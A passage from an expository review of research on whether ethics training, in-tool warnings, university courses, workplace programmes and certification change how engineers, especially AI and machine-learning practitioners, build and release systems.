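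The freelancers' descriptions of their own practice were unreliable. In the questionnaire afterwards, 30 said they store passwords securely without being asked, but 14 of those 30 had just submitted an insecure program.

Giving developers time to think about a task seems to have less effect than having a client say what is wanted. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports an experiment in which some developers first had to write a specification, a description of what their program should do. They stored passwords slightly more securely than the others (*p* = .027), but only 38% of all developers in the study remembered to hash the passwords, and only 14% remembered to salt them.

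Many freelancers said that security belonged in the client's task description. A request puts it there and makes time spent on it part of the job, which a course doesn't do. The people who write task descriptions may therefore need ethics training as much as the engineers do. The engineers still need to know how to carry out the request, as the submissions with Base64 and MD5 show.

### Requests in the age of AI assistants

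Many programmers now ask an AI assistant to write such code. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password experiment in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* to find out whether these programmers still need to be told to store passwords securely. The researchers tested 21 students in a laboratory and 80 freelancers online. Some received no special instruction, and others were told to use an AI tool, to store passwords securely, or to do both.

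Asking for security still significantly improved the freelancers' security scores, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect. Among the students, four of the five given both instructions produced a working program that hashed passwords, compared with two of the five given only the AI instruction, one of the six given only the security instruction, and none of the five given neither. These groups are tiny. Many students also never got their program to work, so those given both instructions may have done better partly because AI helped them finish.

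Screen recordings show students getting good security advice from ChatGPT but leaving it out of their programs. One student, who had only the AI instruction, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer mentioned bcrypt, but the student used only the other suggestions. Another student had the security instruction too, and ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt. After trouble importing the library, the student asked for a method that didn't need one and ended up with a weaker hash and no salt. Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, but some of them still pasted such suggestions into their programs.

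The paper appeared in April 2026, but the students worked in the second half of 2023 and the freelancers in the first half of 2024. Current assistants are far more capable and may hash passwords without being asked. If so, what the assistant does by default could matter more than the programmer's training for a standard task like this one. A coding assistant used at a lender may be less likely to check approval rates for each group unprompted, because the right check depends on the product, the law and the data available.

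### A warning at the moment of choice

Courses, codes and client requests usually reach engineers before they start work. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, instead built an ethics message into the modelling tool. Participants had ten minutes to build the most accurate model they could for approving mortgages, using 10,000 records of real American loan applications. They chose which facts about applicants the model would use from a list that included race, gender and ethnicity.

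For a random half of the participants, selecting one of those three brought up a warning that it could introduce bias. They could ignore the warning. After training a model, everyone saw its accuracy scores, and this half also saw a chart of how often the model approved suitable applicants from each group. They used 1.12 of the three sensitive facts on average, compared with 2.35 for the other half (*p* = .0018).

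Their models were also fairer by one common measure, the equal-opportunity gap. Among applicants recorded as approved, the researchers calculated the share in each group that the model would also approve. The gap is the largest difference in that share between groups. It averaged 4.7 percentage points with the warning and chart and 14.2 points without them (*p* = .0029).

People with the warning and chart nevertheless rated their own models as slightly less acceptable (3.05 out of 7, compared with 3.60) and found the tool slightly less usable. Neither difference was statistically significant.

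The result is promising but needs to be repeated with engineers. The participants were 34 members of the public with at least some college education, recruited online. Li and Toxtli-Hernández started with 48 and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions. Everyone in the treatment group received both the warning and the chart, so the experiment can't show which worked. An American lender also can't lawfully base a credit decision on race, and its data scientists would normally leave race out of the model, so they would need a warning about less obvious inputs, such as a college's default rate.

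Another weakness is that the fairness measure treats past lending decisions as correct, so a model could have a small gap while repeating old discrimination. Each warning is also new to engineers in a ten-minute session. If they saw the same one every week, they might soon dismiss it without reading it, and finding out would require a longer trial in a company's own tools.

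## University ethics courses

A university course lasts weeks, compared with the minute it takes to read a code of ethics or an on-screen warning. But most students won't ship anything until years later, so a course can only change what they ship if its effect lasts. Two studies by the sociologist Erin Cech seem to give conflicting evidence on whether it does. In one, engineering students left college less concerned about public welfare than when they arrived. In the other, working engineers who remembered learning about public welfare in engineering classes were more likely than other engineers to notice ethical issues and act on them. Both studies covered many fields of engineering, not only machine learning.

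### Students' concern over four years of college

In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) analysed survey responses from 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. The students rated how important it was to them to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help people in need. Their average rating on a four-point scale fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth. They also rated the importance of several factors to a successful career, on a five-point scale. By the third year, the rating for "understanding how people use machines" had fallen from 4.28 to 3.55, while the rating for "professional and ethical responsibilities" had fallen only from 4.31 to 4.19.

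The full study, Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covered 326 students, more than half of them at MIT, and followed them until 18 months after graduation. The personal ratings fell by 0.20 points during college, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much students differ from one another. They did not recover once the graduates started work, as Cech and a co-author report in The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*

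Cech had no comparison group of students in other subjects, who may also have become less idealistic between the ages of 18 and 22. The evidence against the engineering programmes is correlational. Students who said in their first year that their programme emphasised ethics, policy and a broad education tended to show a smaller decline. In 2010 Cech called this relationship causal, but students who care about society may notice more ethics in the same lectures. Those ratings, together with gender and college, explained only about 6% of the variation in how much students changed.

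Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, asked nearly the same four questions at four other American universities between 2015 and 2019. Among 278 students, the average hardly changed, from 2.97 to 2.95. On a short test of engineering ethics, students improved slightly, from 5.57 to 5.91 correct answers out of 8. More students also came to reject the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

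The students in this sample volunteered, and most of those who took the first survey dropped out before the last, although the dropouts had initially given similar answers to those who stayed. The study period also included the 2016 presidential election and a national argument about race, which may have sustained students' interest in social questions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that engineering degrees in general reduce concern for the public. Cech's finding may be particular to those four colleges or to the mid-2000s.

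Even if students' concern for public welfare really did decline, that would be compatible with the survey of working engineers. The student study measured the average effect of four years of mostly technical education. A class on public welfare could slow the decline without stopping it, leaving engineers who took the class more concerned than those who didn't.

### Engineers who remember an ethics class

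Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, surveyed a representative sample of more than 500 practising engineers in the United States. They asked whether the engineers had learned about their responsibilities to the public in engineering classes, elsewhere in college, at work or in a professional society. Nearly a third had never had such training. Those who had it in engineering classes understood their responsibilities better and were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one. Training in the other settings made comparatively little difference.

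According to the article in The Conversation, trained engineers were 30% more likely to notice an issue and 52% more likely to take action. These are relative increases, and the article doesn't give the underlying rates. For instance, if 20 in 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 26 in 100 trained engineers would have. Engineers can only act on what they notice, so part of the difference in action follows from the difference in noticing. If both figures compare all trained engineers with all untrained ones, then among engineers who noticed something, the trained ones were only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 / 1.30 ≈ 1.17).

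It is hard to tell whether the classes caused any of this, because Cech and Finelli had to rely on what engineers remembered from college. An engineer who once had to report a manager has a good reason to remember a lecture on whistleblowing. Accredited American programmes must cover professional and ethical responsibilities, yet only about a third of the engineers reported such training in their engineering degree. Some of the rest graduated before the current rules or from unaccredited programmes, but others probably took such a class and forgot it.

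An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 engineers took the same class and it had no effect on any of them. Of the 400 who care a lot about ethics, 60% remember the class and 30% have acted on an ethical issue. Of the other 600, 15% remember the class and 10% have acted on one.

| | Remember the class | Don't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Care a lot | 240, of whom 72 acted | 160, of whom 48 acted |
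| Care less | 90, of whom 9 acted | 510, of whom 51 acted |
| Everyone | 81 of 330 acted (25%) | 99 of 670 acted (15%) |

A survey would find that engineers who remember the class are about two-thirds more likely to have acted, although the class did nothing.

Self-selection could have a similar effect. Students who already care about ethics may choose an ethics elective or a programme that teaches more ethics. Some branches of engineering that teach more about public safety may also give engineers clearer ways to report a danger.

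The weak results for other kinds of training are evidence against the idea that engineers who care about ethics simply remember all their ethics training better. If they did, remembered workplace training should also go with more action, and it hardly did. But a recent compulsory session is easy to remember whether or not someone cares about ethics, so memory may distort the workplace results less. In the University of Michigan's *Educating People-First Engineers*, Cech suggests instead that teaching ethics within an engineering degree signals that it is part of the job, while employers have reasons not to offer training that leads engineers to question their work.

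An earlier pilot reduced one of these difficulties, the differences between engineers' workplaces, by giving everyone the same kind of problem. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning about Ethical Issues?*, Cech and Finelli (2022) asked 120 engineers recruited online to imagine that their boss was falsifying data. In one version, the data concerned whether a phone's face scanner worked equally well on light and dark skin.

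Engineers who recalled training in ethical responsibilities disagreed more strongly that the issue was irrelevant to their work, by one point on a five-point scale (*p* < .001). They were only 0.14 points more comfortable reporting it, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who recalled training specifically about public welfare were about half a point more comfortable, though with such a small sample this may also be chance (*p* = .059). If the classes had an effect, they seem to have done more to help engineers see the issue as relevant to their work than to make them comfortable reporting it.

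### Ethics modules inside computing courses

Many universities now teach ethics in short modules within technical courses, sometimes alongside a separate ethics course. In a circuits class, for example, Cynthia Finelli taught about conflict minerals alongside capacitors, which contain them. Some students were very interested, while others objected that they had come to learn only the technical material. In a machine-learning course, one assignment could have students build a loan model and then compare its errors across groups. They would learn how to do this check and why it matters, and practise it on the kind of work they will later do.

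A survey of 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China gives some support to teaching ethics inside other courses. Frye and Streiner (2026), in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, found that students who had studied ethics this way had 1.76 times the odds of other students of rating professional and ethical responsibilities as more important. For a general ethics or philosophy course, the figure was 1.09, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The researchers surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't tell whether opinions changed after the teaching. Country had a stronger association with the ratings than any kind of teaching did. If American students, who gave the highest ratings, were also more likely to have studied ethics inside other courses, that teaching would look more effective than it was.

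The University of Toronto has studied its modules with a stronger design. Researchers survey students before and after a module and compare them with students who had no module, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. The surveys measure ethical awareness and self-efficacy, the belief that one can do something. The programme began with 400 students and grew within four years to more than 8,000 course enrolments a year, according to the university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*.

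In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?* (2023), Horton, Liu and colleagues asked whether students benefit from taking several ethics modules during their degree, and concluded that a small number may be enough for lasting positive attitudes and self-efficacy. In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (2024), the team looked at students' experience in jobs and internships. Diane Horton, who leads the evaluation, told the University of Toronto that students were better able to identify ethical issues in their work after modules in only one or two courses, and that the modules helped them deal with those issues.

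Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2023) evaluated similar modules at Northeastern University in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. They too reported that students' moral attitudes improved and that students felt better prepared for ethical questions in their careers.

Feeling prepared is useful if it makes someone willing to raise a problem, but it is a poor measure of skill. In the password experiment, nearly half of the freelancers who said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks them to had just failed to do so. An evaluation of a fairness module would be more convincing if it gave students a new dataset some months later, without mentioning fairness, and recorded whether they checked the errors for each group.

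### Do ethics classes change behaviour?

Researchers in other fields have looked more directly at what students do after an ethics class. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two studies that set out to test this, both on cheating by business students. In one, 230 students solved word puzzles, threw away their answer sheets and reported their own scores for a chance at a cash prize. The researchers retrieved the sheets and found that 16% of the students had claimed more words than they had circled. Overall, students who had taken a business ethics course were no less likely to do this.

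In the other study, students reported their own scores on a trivia quiz. Students who had taken the ethics course inflated their scores less than those who hadn't, but only when their reports weren't anonymous. Perhaps the course taught them what other people expected without changing what they wanted to do. If engineers respond the same way, training will work better where someone can see who approved a release. But neither study assigned students to the course at random, and both used small sums of money in a laboratory.

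Schwitzgebel also re-analysed records from two universities that invited students to donate to charity when they registered for classes. Philosophy students, who usually take several ethics courses, gave more often than other students. But they didn't give more often as their studies went on, which suggests that philosophy attracts generous people rather than making them generous.

Far more studies measure attitudes and reasoning, and researchers have combined their results in meta-analyses. These usually report Cohen's *d*:

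*d* = (average with the course − average without it) / standard deviation.

Schwitzgebel discusses two meta-analyses from 2009, which found effect sizes (*d*) of 0.29 for business ethics courses (25 studies) and 0.42 for ethics courses in the sciences (20 studies). If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen student who took the course would outscore one who didn't about 58% of the time in business and 62% in the sciences, compared with 50% for a course with no effect. In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?*, Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2017) combined 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences and concluded that newer courses worked better than older ones.

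These averages probably overstate the courses' effects. Teachers often evaluate their own courses with questions close to what they taught, students can guess which answers their teachers hope for, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Schwitzgebel was struck by how modest the effects were despite these biases, and concluded that there was no compelling evidence that ethics classes change behaviour outside the classroom.

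*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior? Case Study: Teaching the Ethics of Eating Meat* (2020) reports an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, covering purchases before and after the lesson.

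Among students who studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the charity group. The groups differed more in their opinions than in their purchases, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), reported that the share fell from 51% to 42% after a similar lesson. However, the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took that lesson and did not choose the comparison group at random.

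Even a short ethics lesson can therefore change what people do. But buying lunch is an unusually easy test, because the lesson concerned one specific act, the students could act on it within days, a meal without meat was usually on the same menu, and nobody could overrule them. An engineer who wants to remove a college's default rate from a loan model may first have to persuade a credit officer and a lawyer. The result supports teaching engineers about particular decisions they will soon make themselves, such as whether to report errors for each group. It is weaker evidence that a general ethics course taken years earlier would have much effect.

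### Teaching students to intervene

Many courses focus on codes of conduct and leave out what to do when a manager refuses to listen. Cech and colleagues interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most recognised that AI could cause harm, but they often said they did not feel equipped to respond to an unethical situation. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" About a third showed little interest in ethics training, and some called it a box to check off.

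*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes a seven-week course at the University of Michigan meant to fill this gap. Students learned about reporting hotlines, regulators and legal protections for whistleblowers, planned how they would report several kinds of wrongdoing, and wrote a newspaper opinion piece about a technology that worried them. Afterwards they were more worried about the effects of technology on privacy and security, and in written comments they described a stronger sense of responsibility.

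This first version had no comparison group, and only 16 students took it, all by choice. Cech and Finelli argue that this self-selection makes their results conservative, because students who already cared had less room to change. That may be right for attitudes, but such students may also be more willing to learn and use the methods of intervention, in which case a compulsory course would achieve less.

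### Courses that change where people work

A course can also affect releases by changing which company an engineer joins. Some AI safety courses explicitly aim to do this. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs online courses for students and professionals who are considering a move into the field. The share of graduates who later work in AI safety is a poor measure of such a course's effect, because many applicants have already decided to switch.

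A course with more suitable applicants than places could solve this problem by admitting them by lottery. Suppose that two years later, 40% of those who won a place work in AI safety, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The course would then have changed the careers of about 10 in every 100 people it admitted, not all 40 who work in the field.

Even if a course does change graduates' careers, releases may not become safer overall. In the survey of practising engineers, 17% had met an ethical concern serious enough to make them consider leaving their job. If a course persuades the most careful engineer at a lender to leave, the lender's next model may be worse. An evaluator would need to examine releases from both the company the graduate left and the one they joined.

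None of these course studies examined a system that a former student had released, or followed randomly assigned groups of computing students into their jobs. A university could start with coursework it already marks, assigning a fairness module by lottery to some sections of a machine-learning course. In a project the following year, markers who don't know which students took the module could count how many report their model's errors by demographic group. Researchers would need access to employers' records to find out whether the same students still do this at work, under a deadline and with a manager who wants the model released.

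## Ethics and safety training at work

In Cech and Finelli's survey, engineers who remembered training at work were hardly more likely than others to have acted on an ethical issue. Such training should have a better chance of changing a release than a university course taken years earlier, because an employer can teach engineers about the system they are building, which a university can't do, and controls how much time they have to apply the lesson. The small difference in the survey may be partly due to the kind of training that companies choose.

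### What companies offer

Compulsory online modules reach the most people. In its first annual responsible AI report, published in 2024, Microsoft said that 99% of employees had completed its mandatory training, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training*. Completion records help a company satisfy regulators who require training, but completion is a proxy outcome. It shows that employees finished the course, and the 99% includes accountants and sales staff as well as engineers.

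A rate of 99% also makes the course harder to evaluate. Once every team has taken it, the company can no longer compare the faults shipped by trained and untrained teams, unless it staggered the start dates. It also matters who received the training. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions training for older adults affected by AI-enabled fraud, which is unrelated to how engineers build a model.

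Workshops reach fewer people and take more preparation. Google holds one- or two-day sessions for individual teams, and *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* describes workshops developed with Meta in which staff work through interactive cases. Many companies also rely on mentoring and networks of interested staff. Microsoft's responsible-AI community had more than 400 members at the time of its first report. Employees elsewhere have started their own reading groups, newsletters and chat channels.

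Researchers often call for more training at work, but far fewer papers test whether it is effective. Deng and colleagues cite 15 papers that recommend companies provide it, some of which recommend help with working across professions or keeping up with new regulation.

### How engineers learn on the job

Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had created training for practitioners. Most of the practitioners had taught themselves by searching company archives, reading books and research papers, and following people on social media. Many worried about whether they could trust what they found. At one company the same subject had gone by "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI", so a newcomer who didn't know the right term might not find the company's own courses.

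Practitioners also learned from colleagues. One interviewee pointed out that software engineers improve by learning from people with decades at a company. In ethics, though, an experienced colleague may pass on the habits that caused the problem. Some interviewees had to teach their own managers, which is difficult when a team leader silences everyone. In workshops with 21 industry educators, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025, *The Conduit by which Change Happens*) found that this kind of learning continues through several phases of responsible-AI work.

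People who created training told Madaio and colleagues that employers wanted it to be short and able to reach thousands of staff. Many of the creators would have preferred small live classes, where people can ask questions and argue. One said that most people would prefer an instructor, "but self-study scales". Another had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour without much preparation.

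Courses also leaned toward technical skills because these were easier to assess. A trainer can easily check whether an engineer has calculated a model's true positive rate for each group, but marking a judgement about who might be harmed is much harder. Some trainers relied on testimonials and informal feedback instead. At one company, employees said they had heard of its AI principles but couldn't name or explain any of them. Trainers also struggled to teach people how to raise a concern with a manager, which practitioners wanted to learn.

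The study measured only what practitioners said in interviews, and all of them already had some experience of responsible AI. Colleagues with less interest in the subject have probably taught themselves less.

### A quiz that made almost everyone an expert

In *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners*, Pant, Hoda and McIntosh (2024) tested a one-hour workshop on 29 employees of an Australian IT company. After a 20-minute talk, participants filled in a questionnaire, took a 13-question quiz about invented dilemmas, discussed the answers and filled in a second questionnaire. The main outcome was how participants rated their own awareness, understanding and confidence.

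In the first questionnaire, 28% agreed that they were confident about making ethical decisions on AI. In the second, 86% agreed that they felt more confident after taking the quiz. Pant and colleagues report an increase of 59 percentage points, but the two questions measure different things. A person who began with no confidence and gained a little could truthfully disagree with the first statement and agree with the second. The first questionnaire also came after the talk, so it didn't measure what people knew when they arrived. The study had no comparison group.

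Participants took the quiz only once, so their scores can't show improvement either. They averaged 89%, and all but one scored above 75%, the quiz's range for AI ethics experts. But 18 of the 29 had no experience developing AI, so a company couldn't use this quiz to decide who was ready to review a loan model.

### Reaching people who think the subject doesn't concern them

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes a technology organisation where good training and support achieved very little. The researchers observed meetings and working sessions there for about 22 hours in 2023. A governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules, and it coached data scientists individually, but they mostly ignored the material. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation, and another immediately said that a project had no responsible-AI concerns.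 One team filled in the templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

The researchers suspected that these engineers had heard too many familiar news stories about race and gender that seemed unrelated to their work. They therefore used a language model to write stories about harm that an engineer's own system might cause. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because few people use it. The lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. The researchers called these "sticky stories" because they wanted people to remember them.

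They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, only five of whom they classed as already committed to responsible AI. Each participant listed harms that their own project could cause, first without any stories and then, for a different fairness goal, with stories. The researchers randomly chose who would see sticky stories and who would see plainer ones of similar length. They measured the time spent on each task and how many new kinds of harm people found in the second:

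| Stories shown in the second task | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New kinds of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

The sticky stories clearly held people's attention, but it is less clear that they made anyone better at finding harm. The time recorded includes reading, and one participant spent 31 minutes on five stories. Participants could also copy a new kind of harm directly from a story, and the sticky stories covered more varied harms than the plain ones. A stronger test would give people a different system some weeks later, without stories, and count the harms they found.

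The researchers emailed 25 participants two months later to ask what they had changed. Nine replied, six of whom had read sticky stories, so the groups were too small to compare. In a separate check, a language model rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant to the system in question, compared with 98% of the plain ones. Dramatic stories might also lead engineers who remember the trapped employee to spend their time on spectacular accidents and miss a dull error in a college's default rate.

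### Google's moral imagination workshops

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger programme at Google, with more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Teams volunteer to take part. Before each workshop, the facilitators write a story about the future of the team's technology. Participants play users, regulators and other people the technology affects, and then discuss which values are at stake. Finally, they write commitments, such as an investigation or a design change, for the team's goal-setting and product requirements documents.

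Lange and colleagues studied why workshops failed, using facilitators' notes, interviews and observations of 10 sessions. Teams that put commitments into their planning documents showed signs of continuing to discuss them later. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible effect afterwards. Writing commitments down may well help, but teams that were keener to begin with may also have been more willing to do so.

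After one workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the project, and the team shelved the objectives it had committed to in writing. However, other teams remained interested in a presentation and an internal website the team had made.

The facilitators also found that a session could easily go wrong. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions already made, while junior engineers stayed quiet. The facilitators then collected written answers before each discussion, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging him. In another workshop, engineers lost interest when a facilitator made a technical mistake about their system. Teams close to a launch tended to postpone taking part.

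Participants who saw ethics as an obstacle had often just been through a mandatory ethics course or a disappointing ethics review. If the course caused that attitude, a dull compulsory module wastes time and also makes later ethics training harder.

No one knows whether the workshops changed any product. Google had held more than 40 of them when *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) announced research to measure how well they worked. Three years later, Lange and colleagues wrote that they had not formally evaluated outcomes and had no systematic data on whether teams carried out their commitments. They all worked at Google for at least part of the research, and they acknowledge that facilitators may judge their own workshops too kindly. An outsider could still evaluate the workshops fairly cheaply by checking a random sample of the written commitments against what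 the teams released.

### A randomised trial in university laboratories

In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020) tested a similar approach more rigorously in 34 science and engineering laboratories with 184 participating members. They randomly assigned whole laboratories to receive training or carry on as usual.

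Trainers visited each laboratory in the training group twice, for 90 minutes and then for an hour two weeks later. The first session was about managing data, and the second was about who deserves to be named as an author on a paper. A volunteer from the laboratory helped choose one of its real projects as the example and helped lead the discussion, so that the professor would dominate it less.

More than four months later, members of the trained laboratories rated discussion there as more respectful and ethics as more relevant to their work than members of the other laboratories did. Their odds of reporting that their laboratory had an authorship policy were also an estimated 8.4 times as high (e^2.13, from an effect of 2.13 on the log-odds scale). If half the members of the other laboratories reported a policy, for instance, about 89% of those in the trained laboratories would.

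The training had no detectable effect on whether people reported a data management policy (*p* = .93), even though the longer session was about data. Trained members did say they better understood the reasons for having a data management plan. Plemmons and colleagues suggest that scientists may already believe they know how to handle data. Another reason could be the effort involved, since a laboratory can agree on authorship in one conversation, whereas a data policy changes how everyone stores files every day. Reporting a model's errors for each group is more like the data policy, because someone has to do the extra work for every release.

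These outcomes all come from survey answers. The researchers didn't inspect policies or files, and they note that members may have just realised that an existing arrangement counted as an authorship policy. Trained members also reported fewer disagreements, which the researchers took as a sign of a more constructive climate, but Google's facilitators regard quick agreement as a warning sign. More argument about a release after training may well be a sign of a safer AI team.

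The laboratories that took part were also unusually willing. Of the 458 invited at the University of California, Riverside, about 7% completed the study, and each received a $1,000 travel grant. In the trained laboratories, 65% of people answered the final survey, compared with 76% in the others, and those who disliked the training may have been less likely to reply. Like laboratories, AI teams are small groups of specialists with a senior person in charge. But an engineer may need a product manager and a lawyer to agree to a change, whereas a professor can adopt an authorship policy immediately.

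### When researchers counted clicks

Computer security offers evidence about what people do after training. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and recorded who fell for them.

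Employees who had recently completed the annual compulsory security course were no less likely to fall for fake emails than those who had taken it longer ago. The researchers also randomly assigned employees to receive either no further training or one of several kinds that appeared as soon as someone fell for a fake email. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but people who finish an interactive lesson may be more careful anyway.

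Ignoring a suspicious link takes no extra work, and no manager objects to it. If a yearly course can't noticeably change how often employees click such links, a similar compulsory course on AI ethics seems unlikely to persuade an engineer to delay a release.

In another respect, AI teams have an advantage. An attacker needs only one careless employee, whereas one alert engineer may be enough to catch a fault. As an invented example, suppose ten engineers see a model before release and each has a 10% chance of noticing a problem. The chance that at least one notices is

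1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If training raises each engineer's chance of noticing a problem to 15%, the chance that at least one of them notices it rises to about 80%. This is true only if the engineers notice problems independently. People who took the same course and read the same dashboard will tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. The engineer who notices the problem must also persuade the others to fix it.

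### Safer behaviour without fewer injuries

Factories, farms and hospitals have trained workers in safety for much longer than AI companies have. Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006) combined 95 studies covering almost 21,000 people in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*. The most engaging training, in which people watched a correct demonstration, practised it and got feedback, was about three times as effective at teaching knowledge and skills as the least engaging, which used lectures, pamphlets or videos. More engaging training was also associated with larger falls in accidents and illness. All the methods improved behaviour to some extent.

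Most of these studies did not assign people at random, so better-run workplaces may have chosen better training. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covers only randomised trials, 22 in total. The trials gave strong evidence that training makes workers behave more safely, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries or illness. They also did not establish whether more engaging training works better.

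Practice is likely to help because it makes people produce the right answer and shows them their mistakes, whereas modules usually require them only to recognise the right answer. For example, an engineer who calculates sampling weights the wrong way round will see the estimate move further from the truth. Discussion may also help because people find out whether their colleagues would support them if they raised a problem.

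Some arithmetic shows how behaviour can improve a lot while injuries barely change. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year, 20 of which are cuts to the hand, and gloves halve the risk of a cut. Half of the workers wear gloves. Training raises that to 80%. The average risk of a cut, compared with a workforce without gloves, falls from

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

Cuts therefore fall from 20 to 16, and total injuries from 100 to 96. An evaluator watching the workers would see a large improvement, but one counting injuries probably couldn't distinguish the drop from chance. If trained workers also report minor injuries more often, the recorded total could rise.

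The same can happen at a lender that trains its data scientists to compare approval rates by group, if a rule outside the model causes most of the unfair rejections. Factory workers can also usually put on gloves without asking anyone, so the reviews are better evidence for teaching engineers tasks they control than for training them to stop a release.

### Whole teams, real tasks and repetition

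None of these studies compared training whole teams with training the same people individually. The laboratory trial compared team training with no new training, so its benefits might have come from the real project or from two and a half hours of attention. Still, the case for training teams is fairly strong when a fix needs several people's agreement. Google's facilitators recommend groups of 8 to 16 because they found that groups of 20 or more could make more superficial commitments. The manager who can approve changes should attend, and everyone should write down their answers before the manager speaks. Individual training makes more sense for a skill that one person will use, such as calculating error rates.

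The evidence for using real tasks is better, though still indirect. Engineers at Google lost interest when discussion of "fairness" never reached a technical decision, and the stories that participants remembered were about their own systems. Also, if a team adds a fairness test to its model during a session, the release benefits even if everyone forgets the lesson. But preparing such sessions is expensive, and a team that practises only on biased approvals may overlook a privacy leak, so principles are useful for recognising problems the team hasn't practised.

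It is harder to judge whether repeating training helps. In the phishing experiment, people who completed more sessions of some kinds of training were more likely to fail later tests. However, people saw the training only after failing a test, so those who fell for the most emails also received the most training. The effects of the laboratory sessions lasted at least four months, but nobody knows whether they persist when members leave and others join.

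Training AI teams at the start of a project is probably better than training them on a fixed date each year. A lender could hold a 90-minute session whenever a team begins a new model or changes what an existing one predicts. At the end of the session, the team would agree on one test and add it to the project plan. The lender could then count how many of these tests were run before release and how many led teams to change the model.

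## Certification, examinations and legal duties to train

Customers and regulators often want proof that the people who build AI are competent. An examining body can test and certify individuals. An auditor can certify an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, records and reviews that govern its work. A government can require companies to train their staff, with or without a test. Only an examination checks what an individual knows, and none of these measures has to include testing a released system. The best evidence that any of them changes conduct comes from an examination for American investment advisers.

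### An examination that cut its ethics section

Financial representatives in the United States who want to sell investment advice must pass further examinations, one of which is the Series 66. Part of it covers rules and ethics, such as how advisers may charge, when they may hold a client's money, and their duty to put the client's interests first. The rest covers technical subjects such as the theory of capital markets. In January 2010, the share of the examination on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, after calls for more technical training.

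Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change as a natural experiment. They studied nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers who worked at American securities firms between 2007 and 2017. A public database, BrokerCheck, lists any misconduct by these people. About 8% had misconduct on their record, ranging from failing to explain a risk to forgery and theft (Sutherland 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*).

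The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the examination. For example, two advisers in a bank's Denver office in 2014 might have qualified in 2009 and 2010. They would share managers, sales targets and a local market, so a corrupt branch or a bad year should affect both. The researchers also accounted for differences in experience and qualifications. Advisers who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

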